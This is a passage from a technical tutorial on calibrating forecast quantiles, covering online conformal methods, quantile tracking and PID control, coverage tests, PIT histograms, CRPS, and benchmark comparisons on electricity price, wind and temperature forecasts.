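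Sudden changes are harder to handle. If errors switch from the calm type of earlier sections to the volatile type, the window contains both until the last calm error leaves it. When half the window is volatile errors, the fitted 0.9-quantile is 2.58 and covers 80.5% of new errors. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) describes monitoring recent coverage and resetting the estimate when coverage strays too far from the target. Detecting a change takes time, because in 50 independent cases a correct 0.9-quantile misses 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1, so a fall in coverage to 80% (10 misses) is only just distinguishable from chance.

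The Indian electricity-price system in *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* uses a 30-day error window but refits its models every 14 days, 19 times over the 257-day test. Right after a refit, every error in the window comes from an earlier version of the model. This probably matters little when the versions are similar, but after a major upgrade the forecaster should run the new model on past data to get fresh errors.

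A window must also cover the conditions that may occur in the forecast period. Jørgensen, Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Methods for Error Correction of Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasts*, tried a window of 192 hours for Danish wind power. When the wind picked up after 192 calm hours, the linear quantiles extrapolated so badly that some were 10 or even 100 times the actual output. They settled on 5,000 hours, about seven months, which includes both calm and windy periods.

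### Updating the old solution

Refitting the regression to a window of 5,000 cases at every quantile level after each new observation is slow. *Time-adaptive quantile regression* (Møller, Nielsen and Madsen, 2008) presents a faster method. When one error enters the window and the oldest leaves, the best solution of the regression's linear program usually changes little. The simplex algorithm, which solves linear programs by moving from one corner of the allowed region to the next, can therefore start from the old solution.

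For the ten errors from earlier sections, the fitted constant at τ = 0.75 is 2, the eighth smallest error. If −6 leaves the window and −1 enters, the eighth smallest is still 2 and the algorithm takes no steps. If −6 leaves and 8 enters, the eighth smallest becomes 5, which the algorithm reaches in one step. Jørgensen and colleagues report that, with 20 regressors, the algorithm often needs no more than two steps.

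The shortcut gives the same quantiles as a full refit on the same window, with less computation. Any gain in accuracy comes from using recent data. In the 2008 paper, which combined the method with splines to forecast wind power, the adaptive version beat a static quantile regression on every measure the paper considered.

Jørgensen and colleagues start from 51 forecasts of wind power, made the day before from slightly different weather forecasts. A neural network trained on the pinball loss condenses them into 20 corrected forecasts, and the adaptive regression uses these as inputs to predict 13 quantiles. They tested the method on 5,112 hours between March and October 2024. The table gives the average pinball loss relative to that of the 51 raw forecasts, so lower is better.

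| Wind farms | Adaptive regression on raw forecasts | Adaptive regression on corrected forecasts | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Denmark, offshore | 0.841 | 0.845 | 0.905 |
| West Denmark, onshore | 0.959 | 0.806 | 0.816 |
| East Denmark, offshore | 0.844 | 0.811 | 0.788 |
| East Denmark, onshore | 0.534 | 0.523 | 0.496 |

The adaptive method beats the raw forecasts everywhere, but those were not meant to be quantiles. It does better than gradient boosting in the west and worse in the east. The methods differ in more than their updating, so the table does not show how much adaptation contributes. Jørgensen and colleagues removed hours in which operators had probably shut turbines down because of negative prices or grid bottlenecks, since the regression could not predict these shutdowns. Quantiles for all hours would likely be less accurate.

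### Moving the quantile after every error

A forecaster can also drop the window and nudge the quantile after each outcome. Let q_t be the error quantile issued at time t, and let c_t be 1 if the error was at or below q_t and 0 if it was above. The update is

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(τ − c_t),

where the step size η is a positive number in the units of the error. The quantile rises by ητ after an error above it and falls by η(1 − τ) otherwise. This is gradient descent on the pinball loss, whose slope in q is c_t − τ, with a single step per case. Angelopoulos and colleagues call it quantile tracking.

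At τ = 0.9 with η = 100 MW, the quantile rises by 90 MW after a miss and falls by 10 MW after a covered error. The example below uses ten invented evenings and starts with the quantile at 1,300 MW.

| Evening | Quantile issued (MW) | Error (MW) | Covered? | Next quantile (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 400 | yes | 1,290 |
| 2 | 1,290 | −700 | yes | 1,280 |
| 3 | 1,280 | 1,500 | no | 1,370 |
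| 4 | 1,370 | 1,900 | no | 1,460 |
| 5 | 1,460 | 1,450 | yes | 1,450 |
| 6 | 1,450 | 200 | yes | 1,440 |
| 7 | 1,440 | −300 | yes | 1,430 |
| 8 | 1,430 | 900 | yes | 1,420 |
| 9 | 1,420 | 1,100 | yes | 1,410 |
| 10 | 1,410 | −100 | yes | 1,400 |

A fixed quantile of 1,300 MW would also have missed on evening 5. One miss raises the adjusted quantile as much as nine covered errors lower it, so it returns to its starting point only if coverage has been exactly 90%. Here coverage was 80%, so the quantile ended 100 MW higher than it started.

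That link is exact for any sequence of errors. Adding up the updates from 1 to T cancels every quantile except the first and the last:

q_{T+1} − q_1 = η(Tτ − Σ c_t).

Dividing by ηT gives

average coverage − τ = (q_1 − q_{T+1}) / (ηT).

In the example, this is (1,300 − 1,400)/(100 × 10) = −0.1, or 80% instead of 90%.

The gap shrinks to zero as T grows if the quantile stays bounded, which it does when the errors are bounded. Suppose no error exceeds R in absolute value and the quantile starts between −R and R. Whenever the quantile is above R, it covers every error and can only fall, so it never exceeds R + ητ. Similarly, it never drops below −R − η(1 − τ). The gap is therefore at most (2R + η)/(ηT).

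The proof does not depend on the distribution of the errors, their correlation or the quality of the forecaster, so it still holds when the forecaster is replaced. But the bound is loose, and with R = 4,000 MW and η = 100 MW it allows a gap of 22 percentage points after a year of daily forecasts. The exact formula is more useful, giving a gap of at most 1.4 points if the quantile ends the year within 500 MW of where it began.

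### Right on average, wrong for days

Correct average coverage over time is a weak requirement. A forecaster can meet it exactly for the 0.9 quantile by issuing infinity nine days out of ten and minus infinity on the tenth, which gives the user no information. More realistically, a quantile can cover too much for months and then too little during the weeks that matter.

In a wind power example from *Local Matters* (Sanchela and Anand, 2026), a neural network's intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes over 1,000 time steps, but only 54.7% in selected 24-hour windows. Picking out bad windows afterwards exaggerates the drop, but chance does not explain it. If misses were independent, the worst of about 41 such windows would typically still cover around 75%.

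That network had no online correction, but a tracker can have the same fault. The sum above also applies to any stretch of w steps, where the coverage gap equals the quantile's net fall over the stretch divided by ηw. With η = 100 MW, a 0.9-quantile that covers only 55% of the 24 hours in a day must rise by 840 MW that day, which is possible. With η = 1,000 MW it would have to rise by 8,400 MW, which is more than the errors of most systems would allow, so a larger step rules out long runs of misses.

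Sanchela and Anand propose making larger corrections only when recent coverage has been poor. They report better coverage within short windows on nine energy datasets and lower operating costs in a case study.

No step size helps with differences that the forecaster could have foreseen. If calm and volatile evenings occur in random order, a tracker with a small step settles near the best single quantile for both, which covers too few of the volatile ones. The forecaster should therefore fit a quantile regression with the right regressors and let the tracker adjust only an offset θ_t. The issued quantile is then f(x) + z′β_τ + θ_t. The earlier sum still holds, with θ in place of q.

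### The cost of a large step

Even when conditions are stable, a tracker's estimate keeps varying around the true quantile. With independent normal errors of standard deviation 1,000 MW and a step of 100 MW, the estimate of the 0.9-quantile varies around the true value of 1,282 MW with a standard deviation of about 160 MW. An estimate one standard deviation too low covers 87% of errors, and one that is too high by the same amount covers 92%. With a step of 1,000 MW, the standard deviation rises to about 530 MW and those coverages become 77% and 97%.

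Small steps, however, make the quantile slow to adapt. If the errors' standard deviation doubles, the 0.9-quantile must rise by 1,282 MW. A step of 100 MW raises it by only about 16 MW per case at first, while a step of 1,000 MW raises it ten times as fast.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when long-run coverage is enforced. An ideal forecaster's miss count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 30 over 10,000 independent cases at τ = 0.9. A tracker with η = 100 MW whose final quantile is within 2,000 MW of its starting value has a miss count within 20 of the expected 1,000. It can stay that close only by moving away from the right quantile after chance runs of too many or too few misses.

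Some methods must keep the coverage gap below a multiple of T^(−β) on every possible sequence, where a larger β is a stricter limit. On independent data, such a method will sometimes cover an outcome that an ideal forecaster misses, or miss one that the ideal forecaster covers. The number of these disagreements must grow at least as fast as T^max(1/2, β). For β up to 1/2, the limit does not raise this minimum rate, because learning the quantile already leads to about √T disagreements. For larger β, the limit raises the minimum rate to T^β.

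A tracker with a constant step has β = 1, the strictest case. Shrinking the step in proportion to t^(−(1−β)) helps, but the count then grows like T^((1+β)/2), which is faster than the optimal rate. For β = 1/2 and 250,000 cases, the count is about 11,000 with the shrinking step and 500 at the optimal rate, up to constant factors.

Gui and colleagues reach the optimal rate with a simple rule. The forecaster uses the ordinary conformal quantile of all past errors, and overrides it with an interval that covers everything or nothing only when the next outcome could break the limit. The rule stayed within the limit throughout 500 simulated runs of 250,000 steps, and at β = 0.3 the overrides did almost no harm. It suits data that are probably stable. If the errors drift, a quantile of all past errors reacts slowly, and the overrides that repair its coverage are useless as forecasts. They leave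 open how to adapt to drift as well.

In practice, forecasters set the step size by rule of thumb. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a tenth of the largest recent score, which keeps the step in proportion to the errors.

### Adaptive conformal inference and PID control

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021, before quantile tracking. It uses the same update as quantile tracking but applies it to the quantile level instead of the quantile. The forecaster issues the quantile of past errors at the current level, then raises the level by ητ after a miss and lowers it by η(1 − τ) otherwise. Since levels lie between 0 and 1, the coverage proof needs no bound on the errors.

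The drawback appears when the level leaves that range. With τ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, two misses in a row raise the level from 0.9 to 1.08, where the quantile is infinite. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw this on forecasts of Amazon's share price from 2006 to 2014. With η = 0.1, adaptive conformal inference kept coverage very even, but did so by frequently issuing infinite intervals, which the tracker did not need. With η = 0.005, infinite intervals were no longer the problem, but coverage swung noticeably around 90%.

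*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) reports a similar case for 2,000 half-hourly values of electricity demand in New South Wales. A variant that combines several step sizes produced intervals with a median width of 0.53 on the dataset's scale but an infinite average width. The plain tracker covered 95% of outcomes with an average width of 0.528 and never missed twice in a row. The paper's own method produced narrower intervals, at 0.507, but covered 93.3% of outcomes and missed up to three times in a row.

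Conformal PID control, from the 2023 paper, adds two parts to the tracker. Both are borrowed from the PID controllers engineers use to control machines, which respond to present, accumulated and anticipated errors.

- *The integrator* adds a correction that depends on the total coverage gap so far. The correction grows without limit as the gap approaches a set bound, so long-run coverage holds even if the errors are unbounded.
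- *The scorecaster* is a second model that forecasts the next error quantile. Quantile regression on the errors can play this part.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the full controller on four-week-ahead forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in California, made by the ensemble that the US health authorities used. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020/21, the ensemble's 80% intervals missed eight times and the controller's missed three times. The scorecaster was a quantile regression on forecasts, cases and deaths from all 50 states, so it could learn from errors elsewhere. They warn that a scorecaster adds only noise when the errors contain no pattern. They also found that the integrator becomes less useful late in a long series, because one bad month hardly changes a total over all past forecasts.

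Feedback of this kind also works for electricity prices. Agrawal and O'Sullivan cite a study of European day-ahead markets in which a tracker with an integrator raised the coverage of 80% intervals from about 74% to 80%. But a method that reacts to misses can adjust only after they occur. In *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026), a simulated jump in the size of the errors temporarily lowered the coverage of all six methods tested. Coverage fell less for the PID methods than for the variants of adaptive conformal inference, whose coverage also stayed too high for longer once the errors shrank again.

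### Several levels without crossing

Separate trackers for each level soon cross, and sorting their output spoils the calibration. Ding and colleagues solved this in December 2025 with a method that keeps two sets of offsets, one issued and one hidden, and lets the hidden ones cross. It adds the hidden offsets to the forecast and applies isotonic regression to get the issued quantiles. After each outcome, it updates the hidden offsets according to whether the *issued* quantiles covered that outcome.

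Suppose η = 100 MW and the hidden 0.25-quantile is 40 MW above the hidden 0.75-quantile. The method issues their midpoint for both levels, so both issued quantiles cover the outcome or both miss it. After a miss, the hidden 0.25-quantile rises by 25 MW and the hidden 0.75-quantile by 75 MW. After a covered outcome, they fall by 75 MW and 25 MW respectively. Either way, the hidden 0.75-quantile gains 50 MW on the hidden 0.25-quantile and ends up 10 MW above it, so they no longer cross.

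As before, summing the updates shows that the coverage gap at each level equals the net fall in its hidden offset divided by ηT. Ding and colleagues prove that, for bounded errors, the hidden offsets grow slowly enough for this gap to shrink to zero as T grows. Isotonic regression is essential here, because they also construct a sequence for which using sorting instead makes the hidden offsets drift apart forever, until the upper quantile covers every outcome and the lower one covers none.

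The method was tested on forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths by 15 teams for 50 US states, at 23 quantile levels and one to four weeks ahead. Calibration improved for every team at every lead time, and for most teams the remaining calibration error was close to zero. The pinball loss barely changed and often fell slightly, so the better calibration did not require much wider intervals.

A second test used day-ahead forecasts for 264 wind and 226 solar sites in Texas in 2018, at 99 quantile levels. The original wind quantiles were mostly too high and the solar ones too close together, and the method corrected both. Each day's forecasts came out at noon the day before, when that afternoon's output was still unknown, so Ding and colleagues updated the offsets for afternoon and evening hours one day late. The coverage guarantee still holds with such a delay, but its bound becomes looser as the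 delay grows.

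## Testing the quantiles on new data and comparing them with other methods

The last check on the quantiles uses cases that were not used to fit, correct or update them. The obvious measure is coverage, but coverage estimated from a finite number of cases is uncertain. For a year of independent daily forecasts (n = 364) at τ = 0.9, the standard error √(τ(1 − τ)/n) is 1.6 percentage points, so a correct quantile could easily have an observed coverage of 88% or 92%.

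Hourly forecasts supply 24 times as many cases, so the formula gives a standard error of 0.3 points. This is too small, because the hours of one day share the same weather. If all 24 forecasts for a day always missed together, the standard error would still be 1.6 points.

### Tests of coverage

In 1995 the economist Paul Kupiec published a test for the risk models of banks that works for any predictive quantile. Let x be the number of misses in n cases and p the stated miss rate, which is 1 − τ for an upper quantile. The test statistic is

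2 [x log(x/(np)) + (n − x) log((n − x)/(n(1 − p)))].

Kupiec's likelihood-ratio statistic is zero when the observed miss rate equals the stated rate, p = 1 − τ, and grows as the two move apart. If p is right, the statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of samples. With 364 days and τ = 0.9, the expected number of misses is 36.4. Fifty misses give a statistic of 5.1, so the forecaster rejects the quantile. Any number from 26 to 48 passes, which corresponds to coverage between 86.8% and 92.9%. At τ = 0.99, anything from 1 to 7 misses passes, so a quantile that is missed twice as often as stated would pass more than half the time.

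Peter Christoffersen added a test for runs of misses in 1998. Suppose 36 of the 364 days were misses, almost exactly the expected number, but 12 of them came the day after another miss. The miss rate is then 33% on days after a miss (12 of 36) and 7% on other days (24 of 327). The test compares the likelihood of the record under these separate rates with its likelihood under one common rate. The statistic is 17.3, above the same limit of 3.84, so the misses are clearly not independent. A joint test adds this statistic to Kupiec's and uses a limit of 5.99.

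When a forecaster issues several steps at once, such as all 24 hours of tomorrow, one surprise in the weather affects more than one hour, so neighbouring misses are correlated even when every quantile is correct. Testing each hour of the day as its own series mostly avoids this.

Both tests use only the number and order of the misses. If the calm and volatile evenings from earlier sections occur in random order, a forecaster who issues the best single 0.9-quantile for all of them passes both tests, although outcomes exceed that quantile on nearly 20% of volatile evenings.

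### The probability integral transform

A forecaster who issues a whole distribution F can check all levels at once with the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the value F(y) at the outcome y. If 30% of the predicted probability was at or below the outcome, the PIT is 0.3. When coverage is right at every level, the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their histogram is flat. A forecaster who issues a list of quantiles can instead count how many outcomes fall between each pair of neighbouring quantiles. If F jumps at the outcome, as it does for rainfall at 0 mm, the PIT is a random number drawn between the value of F just below the outcome and its value at the outcome.

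The shape of the histogram helps identify the fault. Distributions that are too narrow leave too many outcomes in the outer bins and produce a U shape. Distributions that are too wide produce a hump, and bias produces a slope. For the calm and volatile evenings, a Gaussian with one fixed variance puts 14.5% of outcomes in each of the two middle bins out of ten, 6.2% in each of the second and ninth, and 8.6% in each of the outermost. With 364 cases, each bin should hold about 36, with a standard deviation of almost 6, so the excess in the middle would be noticeable but the shortage in the outermost bins would not.

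A flawed forecast can still produce a flat PIT histogram. Gneiting and Resin describe an "unfocused" forecaster who knows the correct distribution each day but issues an equal mixture of it and a copy shifted up or down at random. The PIT values are uniform because the errors from the upward and downward shifts cancel.

### Quantile reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram often plots observed coverage against the stated level. A stricter version takes one level τ and plots the predicted τ-quantile against the τ-quantile of the outcomes that followed that prediction. If the operator's 0.9-quantile was 25,000 MW on many evenings, demand should have stayed at or below 25,000 MW on 90% of those evenings. Gneiting and Resin prove that a forecaster passes this check at every level if, whenever it issues a given distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. They also point out that a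 perfect forecaster can fail the same check on variances. In the simulated weather of the first section, the ideal forecaster always predicts a variance of 1, but the outcomes over all days have a variance of 2.

Predicted quantiles rarely repeat, so the forecaster has to group similar ones to draw a reliability diagram, and the diagram depends on the grouping. Gneiting and Resin use isotonic regression to choose the groups. The forecaster sorts the cases by predicted quantile, starts with each case as its own group, and merges neighbouring groups whenever the one with the higher predictions has the lower observed quantile. The result is the non-decreasing function of the prediction with the smallest pinball loss. Points on the diagonal mean that users can rely on the predicted quantile without correcting it.

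### What the pinball loss adds to coverage

Coverage can be right for a forecast that contains no information, so comparisons also need the average pinball loss, which is smallest for the true quantile. Gneiting and Resin split it into parts:

average loss = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the loss of the best constant prediction, and it is the same for all forecasters. Discrimination is how far the loss would fall below uncertainty if isotonic regression corrected the predicted values while keeping their order. Miscalibration is the extra loss from using the original values instead of the corrected ones. The table applies this decomposition to forecasts of the 0.9-quantile of the error on calm and volatile evenings, where uncertainty is 0.421.

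| Quantile issued (calm, volatile) | Coverage | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1.28, 3.84) | 90% | 0.070 | 0 | 0.351 |
| A third too small (0.85, 2.56) | 80% | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.389 |
| Best constant (2.58, 2.58) | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.421 |
| Fixed-variance Gaussian (2.87, 2.87) | 91% | 0 | 0.002 | 0.423 |

A forecaster who distinguishes between the evenings but makes every quantile a third too small covers only 80% of outcomes, yet has a lower loss than the constant forecast with perfect coverage. Relabelling would also completely correct the small quantiles, but no adjustment can make the constant forecast distinguish between the evenings.

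The matching measure for intervals is the interval score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty for outcomes outside it. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the outcome missed. The score is proportional to the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, computed it for 1,000 days of the simulated weather from the first section. The historical forecaster's 90% intervals covered 91% of outcomes and the ideal forecaster's covered 88%, so ranking by closeness to 90% would put the historical forecaster, who ignores the weather, ahead of the ideal one. On the interval score, where lower is better, the ideal forecaster scored 4.23, the unfocused forecaster 4.56 and the historical forecaster 5.92.

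They also scored eight methods on real data. The table shows how four of them did at predicting the number of comments on 8,190 Facebook posts. The adaptive forest scales its intervals by an estimate of how uncertain each case is.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, same conformal width for every case | 90% | 3.72 | 12.59 |
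| Random forest, adaptive conformal width | 90% | 1.62 | 7.56 |
| Quantile network, conformal correction | 90% | 1.11 | 6.17 |
| Quantile network, uncorrected | 89% | 1.57 | 4.34 |

The corrected network has the narrowest intervals and exact coverage, so it is the best under the rule "sharpest subject to overall calibration", but the uncorrected network scores much better. Subtracting the width from the score leaves an average penalty of 5.06 for the corrected network and 2.77 for the uncorrected one, so outcomes outside the corrected intervals lay much further away. This may be because the corrected network trains on fewer cases, since the correction needs held-out data.

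The split needs a lot of data. Allen and colleagues recommend at least 500 independent cases, and even with 1,000 the ideal forecaster had a small positive miscalibration term by chance alone. On a dataset of school test scores with only 433 test cases, most methods had more miscalibration than discrimination, so a constant interval would have scored better.

### The continuous ranked probability score

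To compare whole distributions, forecasters average the pinball loss over all levels. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is usually written as

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt,

and it equals twice the integral of the pinball loss over τ from 0 to 1. To see why, take a point t below the outcome. The integrand there is F(t)², which equals 2∫τ dτ over the levels from 0 to F(t). Those are the levels whose quantiles q_τ lie at or below t. Adding up over all t below y counts each level τ over a distance of y − q_τ, so its contribution is 2τ(y − q_τ), twice the pinball loss for an outcome above the quantile. The points above y give 2(1 − τ)(q_τ − y) in the same way.

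The CRPS has the units of the outcome, and for a single-number forecast it is the absolute error. In practice, forecasters approximate it by averaging the pinball losses at many levels, often the 99 percentiles, and doubling the result. Some authors omit the doubling, which does not affect relative comparisons.

The CRPS weights all quantile levels equally, but the tails contribute little to it. For a correct normal distribution, the levels above 0.9 contribute only 3.5% of the expected CRPS, and those above 0.99 contribute 0.05%. A method can therefore have an excellent CRPS and useless reserve levels, so a user who depends on the tails should compare pinball losses there.

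Different scores can also rank the same forecasts differently. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, compare a forecaster who is wrong by 0.1 everywhere with one who is exact except in a narrow region, where the error is 2. Both issue single values, so the CRPS is the average absolute error, which is 0.10 for the first forecaster and 0.13 for the second. The first therefore ranks higher on the CRPS, but scores that penalise large errors less rank the second higher.

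### The rival methods

The simplest alternatives add past errors to the forecast without any regression. Historical simulation uses the raw error quantiles. Plain conformal prediction sorts the absolute errors and extends the interval equally on each side of the forecast, so its endpoints match the intended quantiles only if the errors are symmetric. Both methods give every case in the window the same interval width.

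Historical simulation is simple but has a theoretical justification. In *Residual Distribution Predictive Systems*, Allen, Pescara and Ziegel (2025) add each past error to the new forecast to get a full distribution, then calculate how much one more error of unknown size could change it. With m held-out errors, the highest and lowest possible distribution functions differ by 1/(m + 1), or 0.01 for 99 errors. If the cases are exchangeable, a distribution with the right overall coverage at every level lies between these bounds. They prove that, with held-out errors, this construction is identical to an established conformal method. The forecaster can also adapt the distribution to the new case by multiplying each past error by the ratio of the new case's estimated spread to the past case's. Coverage was about right in their tests, which used only simulated data.

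Instead of fitting straight lines as linear quantile regression does, isotonic distributional regression (IDR) assumes only that a higher forecast never makes high outcomes less likely. Suppose past price forecasts of 20, 24, 27 and 31 were followed by actual prices of 18, 30, 25 and 40. To estimate the probability that the price is at or below 25, the method assigns 1 to each past price at or below 25 and 0 to the others, giving 1, 0, 1, 0. Under the assumption, this probability cannot rise as the forecast increases, so the method averages the middle pair and gets 1, ½, ½, 0. Repeating this for every threshold gives a full distribution for each past forecast. After a forecast of 24 or 27, for instance, prices of 25 and 30 each have probability ½. For a new forecast of 29, halfway between 27 and 31, the method averages the two neighbouring distributions, so 25 and 30 each have probability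 ¼ and 40 has probability ½.

IDR's quantiles minimise the pinball loss among all non-decreasing functions of the forecast, at every level simultaneously. It needs no tuning and its quantiles cannot cross, but it gives no probability to values above the highest past outcome. EasyUQ is IDR applied to the output of an existing forecasting model.

Isotonic quantile regression averaging (iQRA) applies the same idea to linear regression. Quantile Regression Averaging regresses the outcome on several forecasts, and iQRA adds the constraint that no forecast can have a negative coefficient. The linear program normally splits each coefficient into a positive and a negative part, and iQRA removes the negative parts.

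Other methods replace or extend the forecasting model. A distributional network outputs the parameters of a distribution, such as the mean and standard deviation of a normal. Quantile networks and quantile boosting train on the pinball loss from the start and have no separate mean forecast. Models pretrained on many other datasets output a distribution without training on the user's data.

### Electricity prices

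In *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts*, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025) tested iQRA on German day-ahead prices from 2020 to 2024. For each hour they trained 25 small neural networks, which differed only because of randomness in training, on about four years of data. They then fitted seven post-processing methods to the latest 364 days of forecasts, separately for each hour, and repeated everything daily. The table shows average pinball losses in euros per megawatt-hour. Losses for the intervals are averaged over the two ends, and losses for each year over all 99 percentiles, which gives half the CRPS.

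| Method | 98% intervals | 80% intervals | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error quantiles | 1.002 | 4.425 | 11.27 | 5.73 | 7.76 |
| Plain conformal | 0.995 | 4.448 | 11.31 | 5.70 | 7.77 |
| IDR | 1.180 | 4.175 | 11.43 | 5.02 | 7.78 |
| Quantile regression on 25 forecasts | 1.088 | 4.227 | 11.76 | 5.40 | 7.78 |
| Quantile regression on their average | 0.855 | 4.055 | 11.01 | 5.27 | 7.61 |
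| Quantile regression on 25 forecasts, lasso penalty | 0.788 | 3.853 | 11.00 | 5.10 | 7.49 |
| iQRA | 0.781 | 3.864 | 11.01 | 5.13 | 7.48 |

Unconstrained regression on all 25 forecasts was worse than raw error quantiles in every year except 2023. With 25 regressors and 364 cases, the under-coverage formula in an earlier section predicts that about 4.4% of outcomes fall beyond each end of a 98% interval, instead of the stated 1%. Averaging the forecasts before the regression removes most of the problem. The constraint and the lasso penalty do even better because they set most coefficients to zero. iQRA kept 14% of the coefficients on average, or three or four forecasts at a time.

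The forecasts that remained were mostly the lowest and the highest of the 25. Lipiecki and Uniejewski had sorted the forecasts by size before the regression, so the first regressor is always the lowest. Sorting lets a linear regression use the absolute difference between two forecasts, |f₁ − f₂|, because this is the larger minus the smaller. An upper quantile that follows the highest forecast and a lower one that follows the lowest move apart whenever the networks' forecasts differ more.

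iQRA and the lasso did not differ statistically significantly except in 2024, when iQRA was 0.1% better. iQRA's practical advantage is speed. It took 20 seconds to produce one day's forecasts, while the lasso, which has to try 20 penalties at each quantile level, took 600.

A year earlier, the same group had judged IDR more favorably. In *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron (2024) studied Germany and Spain from June 2019 to December 2023. Their point forecasts came from a lasso regression with about 250 inputs. They estimated each method on windows of 28, 56, 91 and 182 days and averaged the resulting distributions. Their benchmarks included a Gaussian with σ estimated on the same windows.

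| Method | Germany 2021 | Germany 2022 | Germany 2023 | Spain 2022 | Spain 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 4.37 | 10.88 | 4.64 | 7.41 | 4.74 |
| Plain conformal | 4.40 | 10.86 | 4.58 | 7.37 | 4.70 |
| IDR | 4.39 | 10.93 | 4.34 | 7.27 | 4.36 |
| Quantile regression on the average forecast | 4.19 | 10.65 | 4.42 | 7.14 | 4.72 |
| Average of the three distributions above | 3.97 | 10.20 | 4.22 | 6.98 | 4.37 |
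| Distributional network | 5.40 | 13.38 | 5.27 | 8.30 | 4.38 |

(The average combines conformal, IDR and quantile regression, not the Gaussian.)

The Gaussian's loss was 0.3% to 5% higher than quantile regression's, depending on the market and year, and 1% to 15% higher over the ten lowest and ten highest percentiles. This Gaussian is a stronger baseline than one with a fixed variance, because its σ follows recent errors and because an average of four normal curves has heavier tails than a single normal curve. Averaging over four windows, instead of using only the longest, reduced the loss by 1% to 5% for a crude point forecast that repeats an earlier day's price.

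The quality of the point forecast mattered far more than the choice among these methods. The same Gaussian method gave a loss 1.7 to 2.5 times as high around the crude forecast as around the lasso regression forecast.

How well IDR does depends on the market's recent history. It beat quantile regression by 8% in Spain and 2% in Germany in 2023, when prices were settling after the energy crisis, and it also did best in Germany in 2023 in the later study. This is probably because raw errors from the crisis make every interval too wide, whereas IDR draws mainly on days with similar price forecasts. IDR did poorly at the extremes. In Spain in 2021, its loss over the 20 outer percentiles was 16% higher than that of quantile regression, which is consistent with IDR's inability to put probability above the highest past price.

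In 2024, Lipiecki and colleagues found IDR significantly more accurate than conformal prediction over the whole test in both countries, and more accurate than quantile regression in Spain. IDR also added the most to the combined distribution, whose loss was 2% to 7% below that of quantile regression alone. These results do not support the 2025 paper's description of IDR's earlier performance as "rather disappointing" or its report that conformal prediction had beaten it. The evidence from both papers is consistent with IDR performing unevenly on its own but being useful as part of an average.

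The distributional network predicted four parameters of a flexible skewed distribution. It was competitive in the first 18 months in Germany, but in 2021 and 2022 its loss was more than 25% higher than quantile regression's. Its settings had been tuned on German data up to 2018, and the team did not repeat the tuning, which takes two to three weeks. Quantile regression on all the windows took 10 to 15 minutes for the whole test.

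### Temperature and wind forecasts

*Leveraging deterministic weather forecasts for in-situ probabilistic temperature predictions via deep learning* has the clearest test of a Gaussian with a constant variance per group. The forecasts came from a Canadian weather model and covered up to ten days ahead at 1,066 North American stations. Landry, Charantonis and Monteleoni fitted the methods on data from 2019 and 2020 and tested them on data from January to November 2021. The errors and scores are in degrees.

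| Method | CRPS | Root-mean-square error of the centre | Pinball loss at 0.05 | Pinball loss at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ fixed per station, start time, lead time and month | 1.921 | 3.78 | 0.392 | 0.375 |
| Linear quantile regression | 1.897 | 3.60 | 0.462 | 0.436 |
| Linear model of a normal distribution | 1.700 | 3.33 | 0.346 | 0.327 |
| Network, normal distribution | 1.633 | 3.23 | 0.335 | 0.301 |
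| Network, 32 quantiles | 1.635 | 3.23 | 0.323 | 0.295 |

The networks' CRPS is about 15% lower than the fixed Gaussian's. The Gaussian's shape does not explain this gap, because a network that also issues normal distributions does as well as one that issues quantiles. The error of the networks' central forecast is also about 15% lower, so most of the gain comes from this improvement, which the networks get from wind, humidity and other variables. Not assuming a normal shape helps a little in the tails, where the quantile network's loss is 2% to 4% below the normal network's.

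Linear quantile regression beat the fixed Gaussian by only 1% overall but was 16% to 18% worse at the 0.05 and 0.95 levels. Landry and colleagues suspect that a linear model is too simple to predict 32 related quantiles. Overfitting seems at least as likely. They fitted separate coefficients for every station, start time and lead time, so each fit had about 600 training days for some 20 useful predictors, and neighbouring days are not independent. Estimating the two parameters of a normal distribution from the same data is much easier.

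A simple method can also work for a modern weather model. In *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models*, Bülte, Horat and colleagues (2024) took single forecasts from Pangu-Weather, one of the first machine-learning models to beat physics-based ones. Using data from 2018 to 2021, they fitted EasyUQ at each point of a grid over Europe, as well as a network that outputs a normal distribution. They compared both with the European weather centre's 50-run physics-based ensemble on data from 2022. The table gives the CRPS for temperature near the ground (degrees) and for the west–east wind (metres per second).

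| Variable and lead time | Physics-based ensemble | EasyUQ | Network, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 6–48 hours | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Temperature, 48–120 hours | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Temperature, beyond 120 hours | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Wind, 6–48 hours | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Wind, 48–120 hours | 0.96 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Wind, beyond 120 hours | 1.54 | 1.70 | 1.68 |

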